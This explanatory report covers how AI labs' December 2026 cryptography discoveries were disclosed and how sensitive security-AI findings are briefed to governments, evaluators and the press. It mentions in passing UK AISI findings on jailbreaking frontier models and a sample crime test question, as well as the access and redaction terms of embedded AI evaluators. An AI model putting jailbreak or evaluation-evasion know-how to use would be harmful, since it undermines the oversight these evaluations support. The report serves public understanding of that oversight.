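On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems, mainly classified and military networks, to speed up their migration immediately. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and called the threat significant. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office assessed that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the call to migrate that night. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate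 encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA had not named the companies behind the discoveries or the algorithms, or made clear whether it meant anything beyond Anthropic's lattice work.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move faster. Soghoian points out that the statement seems to refer to the published lattice results, not the private discoveries people were worried about. British officials confirmed the same day that an undisclosed discovery existed and that it posed no immediate threat, according to a news report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

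On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that cleared up part of the confusion. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They would finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

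#### The reported pauses and proposals

Most of what is known about the government's requests comes from anonymous sources. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November and, according to one source, Anthropic's had been on hold since October. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported OpenAI's pause, The New York Times then attributed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA, and Reuters added Google. Reports from three outlets are stronger evidence than a report from one, but some of the outlets may have talked to the same people.

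The Reuters sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

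The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions. On 8 December it disputed the reports that it had asked companies to pause this research, and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*). The companies' public remarks fit the reports better than the denial, but don't prove them. Their joint statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, which would be odd to include if nobody had suggested slowing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees what.

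Soghoian writes that the NSA has "shut down" the research, a stronger claim than Reuters made. Reuters's sources described requests, which a company can refuse.

| Claim | Basis, as of 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Official statements by US agencies and by both companies |
| The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Both companies, on the record |
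| They affect 256-bit elliptic curves | Inference from the NSA's guidance, and one unnamed source |
| They affect RSA | Posts by one chief executive; the NSA's guidance points the other way |
| The NSA asked three companies to pause research | Unnamed sources; the NSA disputes it |
| The NSA proposed clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources |
| How much an attack would cost | No public information |

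### An urgent warning with no named algorithm

Officials told people to hurry, and also that there was no immediate threat. Both can be true. Michele Mosca, a mathematician, gave a simple rule for this situation: data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until someone can break the encryption

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, migrating to new encryption takes 3, and an attack on the current encryption becomes practical in 10. An adversary can record the hospital's traffic today and read it once the attack works. Records sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until 23 years from now but will be readable after 10, so the hospital should hurry even though nobody can read anything yet. A shop that needs to keep its orders secret for only one year doesn't have this problem, since 1 + 3 is less than 10. SMBlog's *The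 NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steve Bellovin, makes the same distinction between the NSA's secrets, which must be kept for 75 years or more, and his own shopping history, which he doesn't mind someone reading in 2101.

The agencies described the threat as "significant" in one document and as neither immediate nor widespread in another. They left readers to reconcile the two, though they could have explained the threat in two sentences. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) found that some people took the NSA's release as proof that all cryptography was broken, others took it as proof that everything was fine, and others thought it depended on the circumstances.

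#### How experts filled the gap

The NSA's technical guidance hinted at the finding, because operators can't replace an algorithm unless they know which one to look for. Its examples included elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the same day, Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit curves, which much of the internet uses, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He noted that the NSA accepted RSA as a stopgap, and that it now allowed a method combining old and new algorithms, which it had previously opposed, because that method was already widely available. He also inferred that the attack used ordinary computers, because the agencies had announced no progress in quantum computing.

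This is careful reasoning, but the list has a more ordinary explanation as well. Garrett points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so a curve missing from its approved list isn't necessarily weak. Matishak and Martin add that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them is approved for US national security systems. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, then reported that a reliable source had told him that P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. Most readers will not know that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than it should be, even if nobody can yet attack a real system.

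Others added to the confusion. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote after a private briefing that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He later softened this to advice to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warnings. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right about the public evidence, but the government and the companies had not released the rest. Two days later the companies confirmed they had found real weaknesses.

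#### What the vagueness cost

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrencies, which depend on elliptic curves, fell sharply while shares in security companies soared. By Saturday a US official was assuring people that they did not need to hoard food. A precise announcement that bitcoin's curve was weak might have caused a larger fall, so it would be unfair to blame the announcement's vagueness for all of it. But a precise announcement would have given owners of unaffected systems less reason to worry.

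The harm to people who run computer systems is harder to see. An engineer with a month's budget for repairs needed to know whether to start with RSA or elliptic curves, and Prince and Valsorda gave opposite answers. Soghoian fears that an upgrade rushed through without time for planning and testing will take important systems down. The warning did have some of its intended effect, since Google and Mozilla sped up their own migrations.

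Withholding the algorithm's name gave little protection, because careful attackers could guess it by the evening of 2 December. An intelligence service has many mathematicians and can read a list of curves as well as Valsorda can. The name was more useful to defenders than to attackers, who most need the method, which is still secret.

### Whether holding back was justified

The argument for secrecy is stronger here than for most software flaws because the repair takes years, and some equipment has cryptography that can never be changed. If the companies published their method, anyone who could afford the computing could use it to attack every system that had not yet migrated and to decrypt traffic recorded long ago. The companies could not withdraw the method once it was public, but if they hold it back now, they can still publish it in 2028.

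It is unclear how long the secret will last. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third laboratory could too, even if the weaknesses were not the same. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. Neither figure is solid, though, and a general lag in ability is weak evidence of who will find a particular piece of mathematics first. Schneier expects a halt at OpenAI to help for a few months, until models that anyone can download catch up.

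Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. That is true in the long run, but keeping a finding secret for only a year is still useful if the most exposed organisations migrate in that year, and they will migrate sooner if they know what to replace.

A pause in research is much harder to defend than a delay in publication. Organizations are moving to the post-quantum standards, which are newer than RSA and have had less scrutiny. The NSA's advice at first surprised Schneier, because less-studied algorithms might be more vulnerable to AI. Valsorda took comfort from the lattice papers, which showed that AI companies had been attacking the new standards and had found no practical attack. If the companies have stopped looking, those results will become less reassuring with each new model, and any weakness in the new standards will go unnoticed for longer. CIRG asks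 the companies to do more of this work and to report which systems withstood the attacks.

Secrecy also excludes people who could help. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they speak. Academic cryptographers have therefore said little about what the findings mean, leaving the public to rely on people who were guessing. Many of the best people in the field are not American, and under the reported clearance rule, some foreign researchers could lose access to their own results, much like the "blind contributors" in Horizon Europe projects.

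The NSA has a conflict of interest because it reads other countries' messages and also advises Americans on how to protect theirs. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls two reasons for distrust. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which the government would have held keys, until a researcher found a serious flaw in it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken encryption, including its influence on a NIST standard for generating random numbers, which NIST later withdrew. In December 2026 the NSA instead told people to abandon algorithms it might have preferred to exploit, which is some evidence of good faith but doesn't show how long it had known about the weaknesses. A right to see every finding first would let the NSA exploit each weakness until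 somebody fixed it.

On the public evidence, the companies were right to withhold the method. The agencies should have named the affected algorithms, or at least said which ones to replace first and why. Nobody has made a public case for stopping the research.

### What to ask before agreeing

A university team is in a weaker position than Google because it has fewer lawyers and the government making the request may also fund its next grant. The team should ask for the request in writing and pass it to the university's lawyers before anyone agrees to anything by phone.

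**Legal basis.** The team needs to know whether the law requires it to comply. In the United States, the order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so whether a finding can be classified may depend more on the contract than on the subject. A secrecy order can bind a private inventor, but only after someone files a patent application. NSDD-189 rules out restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research unless a statute provides for them. Courts can forbid publication but rarely do. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case six months later after others had published similar material. A Horizon Europe team can't agree on its own to withhold a public deliverable, because that changes the deliverable's marking, which requires the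 granting authority's approval.

A request to withhold "the research" could cover the attack code, the method, the name of the affected product, a student's thesis and all future work on the subject. The team should list these separately and ask what harm publishing each would do. It should also ask whether every member, including foreign nationals, may still read and continue the work.

If an agreement to hold back a finding has no end date, the agency has no reason to return to the question. The Dutch security firm Midnight Blue found flaws in TETRA, a radio standard used by police in many countries, and waited about a year and a half before publishing in 2023, while a government agency warned users. A team can accept a wait that long if the agreement has an end date and ends early if someone else publishes the finding or attackers begin to use it.

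**Appeal.** The committee that was proposed in 1981 is still a reasonable model, because the agency chose only a minority of its members. The team should ask for at least one cleared expert who doesn't work for the agency. It should also ask whether the agency intends to use the finding while it stays secret. If it gets no answer, it can try to deal with a body whose only job is defence, although these can be hard to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

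While the team is holding back a finding, it should never agree to deny that the finding exists or to call a weak system safe. It should settle on one text with the agency before any warning goes out, so that the public doesn't get different versions. The text should cover which systems users need to change, how soon and in what order, as well as what the team is withholding and when it will say more.

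In an invented example, a university team with a public grant uses an AI model to find a weakness in the cipher that protects ambulance radios in several countries. The interior ministry asks for silence, and the two sides negotiate:

| Question | What the ministry first asks | What they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | "National security" | A voluntary agreement; the ministry confirms that it has not classified anything |
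| Scope | All research on the cipher | The attack code and the method; the team may continue its work and test the replacement |
| End date | None | Nine months, or sooner if someone else publishes or an attack occurs; an extension needs new written reasons |
| Appeal | To the minister | To three cleared cryptographers, only one of whom the ministry chooses |
| Public statement | None | Within 14 days, both name the cipher and tell ambulance services what to switch to |

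If the ministry had rejected every change, the team would have lost nothing by refusing to sign. It could still have held back the attack code for nine months voluntarily, and it could have warned the ambulance services the same week.

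## Briefing ministers, legislators and regulators

In the ambulance-radio example, the interior ministry knows how the attack works, while the public learns only which cipher is weak and what should replace it. Policy makers often get a fuller version because they can act on the extra detail. A minister can pay for new radios, for example, and a regulator can order a product off the market. But nobody outside the briefing can check the advice.

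In October 2002, US intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter paper on the same subject. The classified text recorded dissents by State and Energy Department analysts and marked many claims as judgements. The Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped many of these qualifications, which made the agencies seem surer than they were. A public version can leave out detail, but it should include the same doubts as the private one.

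### Three kinds of briefing

| | Classified briefing | Restricted annex | Public policy brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | People with the necessary clearance and a need to know | Named readers who accept conditions | Anyone |
| Typical content | Weaknesses in equipment now in use | Detailed test results | The main finding, its limits and a recommendation |
| What readers can do with it | Act on it, but not repeat it to uncleared colleagues | Keep it and discuss it with other approved readers | Quote it, dispute it or show it to any expert |

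A classified briefing suits a minister better than a legislator, because a minister can give orders without explaining them in full, while a legislator has to persuade others in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry if they knew how their government interpreted a surveillance law, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. Two years later, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had used the law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

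Most of the sensitive results in security-AI research are unclassified, so a restricted annex is often enough. National authorities can ask for the results of a Horizon Europe security project, but a parliamentary committee probably doesn't count as a national authority. Partners who want a committee to read a restricted annex should therefore ask the granting authority to approve the committee as a reader, along with at least one adviser who works for neither the project nor the ministry. A carefully edited public document may also be enough. For example, GAO's report to Congress on chatbots was enough for announcing hearings.

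### What the UK AI Security Institute publishes

The AI Security Institute says in its research agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. It lists six areas of risk but gives no details of its work on one of them, dual-use science, which concerns AI models that are good at scientific tasks and could help someone misuse science. It says more about its work on crime. It prints a sample test question, which asks how to embezzle money without alerting a company's internal controls, and acknowledges that its tests so far have used only text and single questions.

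The institute shares its findings mainly with the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners, and works more broadly with other countries' institutes. It also plans to share its results on crime with government partners, partly to help them decide where to concentrate police resources. It already tells AI developers about weaknesses in their safeguards.

UK AISI is more secretive about its methods in dual-use science than about its results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes many findings on biology and chemistry. In one study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in a laboratory. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set of instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. The institute withholds the details of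 its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so readers can't judge for themselves how closely the tasks resemble a real threat.

A minister could easily take "4.7 times the odds" to mean "4.7 times as likely". Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high as the internet group's. The study's margin of error, from 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds, would put the rate between 41% and 66%. A brief should give the success rates of both groups instead.

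#### How the report presents results

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Many of its graphs show only the best result achieved so far, so the line never falls. These graphs are a good way to show a minister what AI can now do, but they don't show which company's model is the most dangerous, and UK AISI says it doesn't aim to compare models or developers. For example, the report describes a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but omits the models' names, which a department choosing a model would need.

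The summary also leaves out a qualification to its claim that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take, doubles roughly every eight months. In the main text, the institute calls eight months an upper bound, so the true figure may be shorter. Doubling every six months would mean sixteenfold growth over two years instead of eightfold, so a minister who plans cyber defences from the summary alone could prepare for half the growth that occurs.

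The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists several aims besides public transparency and trust. The government wants to "cut through hype and misinformation", inform policy and guide its work with AI developers. It also wants to highlight the institute's "world-leading technical work", so it has an interest in the results looking impressive. The government could achieve all of these aims without naming the models.

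#### How its practice has changed

When the institute published its first test results in May 2024, it called the five publicly available models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers learned that basic jailbreaks worked but not which companies' models they worked on. Later that year, the institute and its US counterpart published joint tests that named the models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* again left models unnamed, but the 2026 cyber test named GPT-6.2 Astra.

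The institute has therefore become more open about individual models but not about how they compare. This is probably because a ranking would embarrass companies whose goodwill it needs. Ministers could still ask for the names in a restricted annex. The companies would then know that they could lose a government contract over a poor result, even if the public never saw it.

### Sharing between national institutes

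Several countries now have institutes like the UK's. At the first meeting of their international network, in November 2024, they agreed to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way to decide what is appropriate for the two institutes closest to the leading AI companies. (The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

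An institute would ask whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, it shares the information with the whole network. If either answer is yes, it doesn't, though it may still tell a trusted ally. It decides unclear cases individually. Thurnherr sorts the main kinds of information as follows:

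| Share with the network | Decide case by case | Don't share with the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing models and managing risk | Test results, once the model is on the market | Test results before the model's release |
| Testing software, such as the UK's Inspect | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Unfinished safety research | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |
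| Lessons about running an institute | Risk estimates and forecasts | Model weights and training secrets |

The risk of losing companies' trust is most serious where institutes depend on companies to share information voluntarily. A company that thinks its secrets will reach many governments can stop sharing them, and the institute may not know enough to ask for what is missing. Thurnherr notes that this concern would matter less if institutes could compel companies to provide information.

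Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak could harm national security. A method for testing whether a model can do something dangerous usually includes a way to make it do so, which a criminal could copy. Even a result without the method may show a rival which line of research is worth pursuing.

But secrecy also has drawbacks. If institutes don't share their standards, companies may face conflicting demands, or move to the country with the weakest rules. Sharing also avoids duplicated work, although Thurnherr warns against eliminating duplication entirely. If every institute used the same test, they would all miss the same problems.

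The table is a tentative judgement made from the point of view of British and American interests. Other countries most need a result before a model's release, while they can still prepare, but Thurnherr would withhold it then. Institutes could reduce this conflict by sharing only part of the result before release. A week beforehand, for instance, they could warn the network that a model can break into poorly defended company systems, but withhold the test and the developer's secrets. The developer might still object, since even the warning would reveal something about an unreleased product.

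### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 some AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices and examine their internal systems. Legislators who rely on the resulting reports, like readers of a public intelligence paper, can't see some of the evidence the evaluators saw. They need to know what the company could remove from a report and whether the evaluator could tell them about any removals.

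Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has instead given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

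OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. More detailed terms appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

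| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | METR's redaction statement mentions no right to delay | OpenAI receives the report before release and may ask for a delay |
| Veto | None | None over the whole report, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
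| What the public learns | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused |

#### What Anthropic removed

METR's October assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers can see that the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

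An outside evaluator can also compare what a company publishes with what it says privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic judged the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

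The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out a doubt that a regulator would want to know about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

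#### What OpenAI keeps private

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about that model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce doesn't list any government body among the recipients, so a regulator may never learn what the evaluators found in the internal model.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests closing this gap by having the evaluator send a government body a largely unredacted report if a company fails to deal with a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. The paper acknowledges that this might make companies less willing to host evaluators. A law requiring companies to host them would remove that difficulty.

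Even narrow redaction rights can be hard to police. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting companies remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Many unfavourable findings are also commercially sensitive, because they may drive customers away. An agreement should therefore specify who decides when a finding is both.

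Policy makers also need to know how much the evaluator could examine. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, but the pilots appear much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of its agreement. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but legislators now know to check the scope of Apollo's report before they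 rely on a reassuring conclusion.

### How two EU projects wrote for policy makers

ALIGNER and popAI, two EU-funded projects on AI in policing, began in October 2021, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. ALIGNER described situations in which police might need AI or face criminals who use it, classified the crimes and assessed the technologies. It used this work to write policy recommendations and a research roadmap for police, policy makers, funders and researchers. According to CORDIS, the recommendations were due after 12 months and then once a year, and the project planned to update the roadmap every six months.

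This schedule gave ALIGNER several chances to reach the people writing the AI Act. The first two sets of recommendations were due before negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The last was due in September 2024, too late to change the text but in time to help police forces apply it. A project that saves its recommendations for its final report may deliver them after the decision has been made.

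popAI wrote separately for different groups. Its documents on CORDIS include white papers for police, civil society and technology developers, as well as policy briefs on the main concerns about AI in security. Each white paper contains recommendations both for and from its group, so people outside the police could contribute as well as read. The project also published priorities that citizens had drawn up, and a roadmap to help police and policy officers with compliance and certification.

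Separate versions make it easier to address what each group can do, but also to tell each group what it wants to hear. Publishing all of them, as popAI did, lets a civil liberties group check what the project told the police. The lists of deliverables don't show whether either project changed a law or a police rule. To find out, a project could record which officials used its briefs and compare its recommendations with later decisions.

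### How to structure a brief

A short brief can state the finding, how confident the researchers are, what they have withheld and why, and which decision the finding affects. No trial has shown that this four-part structure is the best one, but several of the parts have been used in practice.

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%. In experiments in 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers understand such words more consistently when the numbers appear next to them. A brief should include both the word and the number, but only if the researchers have a basis for the number. Otherwise, it is better to describe the evidence and its main weakness.

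METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a useful model for handling withheld material. It states near the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators also tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. Marking conclusions this way is more helpful than a general warning because a minister can see which recommendations outsiders can check.

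The partners in the invented baggage-screening project could use the structure for a public brief to the transport ministry, which is considering whether airports may search fewer bags by hand once they install the software:

| Part | What the brief contains |
|---|---|
| Finding | The prototype detected 94% of weapons and imitation explosives on average, but did much worse when they were packed in one particular way. |
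| Confidence | The national aviation authority has checked the average against the full results. Nobody has tested the prototype at a working airport, where it may do worse. |
| Withheld | The packing arrangement and the detailed detection rates, because they would help a smuggler. A restricted annex also covers how staff use the software. The partners will review these restrictions after the manufacturer has retrained the model. |
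| Decision | Airports should not reduce manual searches yet. The ministry should reconsider after the retrained model has passed an independent test at a working airport. |

The ministry's annex includes the finding that the airport staff rarely check cleared bags. This finding strengthens the case against reducing manual searches, but the partners can't publish it yet. The known weakness and the lack of an airport test support the recommendation without it, so a passenger group or a rival manufacturer can challenge the public argument. If the recommendation depended on this finding alone, the brief would have to state that its main evidence was in the annex, and the ministry should ask an independent expert to read the annex before deciding.

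## Speaking to journalists and the public

A journalist has only the public text, whereas a minister who doubts the 94% average can ask to see the restricted annex. Journalists often have only an hour to read the text, and may pass on a single number to people who will read nothing else. The team should choose that number before any journalist calls.

### Preparing a release

The team first writes an internal page stating the main claim, its limits and what it is withholding. The team should work from the public version of the results, because people who know the restricted version tend to let details slip. In the hypothetical baggage-screening project, the partners can take all three points from their public brief for the transport ministry.

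Everyone who has to clear a press release should get a specific question and a deadline. For example, the manufacturer checks for trade secrets and the security officer for anything on the restricted list. Partners without a specific question tend to rewrite the text in their own favour, cutting the weaknesses first. The researchers who ran the tests should read the release last, after the press officers have edited it. A Horizon Europe project must inform its granting authority before seeking wide coverage.

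| First draft | Problem | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "AI catches 94% of bombs at airports" | The tests used weapons and imitation explosives, and no airport took part in them | "In the developers' tests, a prototype detected 94% of weapons and imitation explosives" |
| "It struggles only when a weapon lies beside" a named object | This gives away the arrangement | "It did much worse with one way of packing, which we are not describing because that would help a smuggler" |
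| "Passengers will be safer" | Nobody has measured this | Leave it out |

One spokesperson, with a deputy, should answer all questions. A scientist who ran the tests is usually the best choice, because journalists ask how the team reached its findings. The spokesperson needs written responses to likely questions, including those the team can't answer, and should be willing to say "I don't know".

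An embargo is an agreement that journalists may read a text early but not publish it before a set time. It helps with a long or technical report because reporters can use the extra days to consult outside experts, if the terms allow them to share the text. An embargo binds only those who accepted it beforehand, and a leak is always possible, so the text must contain only what the team could publish on the day they share it. Regulators and the people most affected should hear about the findings before the press does.

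If a published figure is wrong, the team should correct the release at the same web address, date the change and tell the reporters who used the figure. It should ask newspapers to correct facts but not tone. If the team releases a restricted detail by accident, it should take the text down without a public correction, which would draw attention to the detail. It should also tell the security officer at once and assume that somebody has a copy.

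### What a release can give away

Press officers want a picture, a lively quotation and a concrete example, which are often what the authors removed from the paper. A photograph of a researcher packing a test bag could show the arrangement of items that fools the system, and a screen in the background could show the alarm settings. A quotation such as "we were amazed that something in every traveller's bag could fool it" narrows the search for the weakness.

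A spokesperson can also give away information in an interview by ruling out wrong guesses. If a reporter suggests six arrangements, and the spokesperson truthfully denies five and declines to comment on the sixth, the reporter knows the sixth is correct. The spokesperson should refuse to discuss any guess, starting with the first. Someone outside the project should read the release, captions and prepared answers alongside the paper, as in the tests for combining public documents.

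### One trial with two error rates

Even an accurate percentage can mislead readers who don't know what it is a percentage of. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police tried it ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six trials from the control rooms and described them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

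The analysis covered 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had found the right person eight times and the wrong one 14 times.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many alerts did a check confirm? | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| How many people stopped were the right ones? | 8 of 22 | 36% |
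| How many alerts did officers reject themselves? | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| How many passing faces set off a false alert? | False alerts divided by faces scanned | About 0.1%, according to the Met |

Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported for ABC News that 81% of those flagged were innocent. That figure counts 34 of 42 alerts as errors, but nobody checked 20 of those 34, and Fussey and Murray, who conducted the study, warn against treating unchecked alerts as errors. The system was wrong in at least 14 cases (33%) and at most 34 (81%). The article also stated that the police had commissioned the study, although the researchers had outside funding.

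The Met responded with the figure in the last row. The news site Verdict quoted its claim of one mistake in 1,000 cases, and DIGIT attributed the figure to the force's senior technologist, Johanna Morley, who was counting each face scanned as a case. The Essex report lists the alerts and the watchlist size for each trial but not the number of faces scanned, so readers can't recalculate the rate from its tables. If the Met's figure covers the same six trials, 14 to 34 false alerts would mean that the cameras scanned between 14,000 and 34,000 faces, which is plausible because they normally scan thousands an hour.

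Both figures can therefore be right. Thirty-four false alerts among 34,000 faces is one in 1,000, and the same 34 among 42 alerts is 81%. The two figures differ so much because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist. If five of 10,000 passers-by are wanted, a system that recognises four of the five and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will produce four correct alerts and about ten false ones, so 29% of its alerts will be correct. If 50 of the passers-by were wanted, the same system would produce 40 correct alerts and about ten false ones, and 80% would be correct.

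A release can give the raw counts of faces, alerts, stops and confirmed matches, as well as the number of alerts that nobody checked. These counts serve both passers-by, who want to know the chance of a false alert, and officers, who need to know how often an alert is right before they stop someone.

The Met saw a draft of the Essex report and declined its right of reply. After publication, its deputy assistant commissioner, Duncan Ball, complained about the report's "negative and unbalanced tone" and stressed that a human always made the final decision to stop someone. That is weak reassurance, because officers had judged all 14 wrong matches credible. The Met would have done better to put its own figure, with the number of faces, into the report.

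#### What later tests found

The system has improved a great deal since 2019. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, suggested about one false alert in 6,000 faces at the default setting, according to Biometric Update. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. British Transport Police had less success when they tried the technology at London railway stations, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

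| | Alerts | Correct | Share correct | False alerts per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 8 confirmed | At least 19% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Met, 2024–25 | 2,077 | 2,067 | 99.5% | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Rail trial, to June 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0% | About 1 in 330,000 |

The last two rows have almost the same error rate per face, yet nearly every alert was right in one and the only alert was wrong in the other. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the rail trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000 without leading directly to an arrest. A police force could truthfully advertise that trial as almost free of false alerts.

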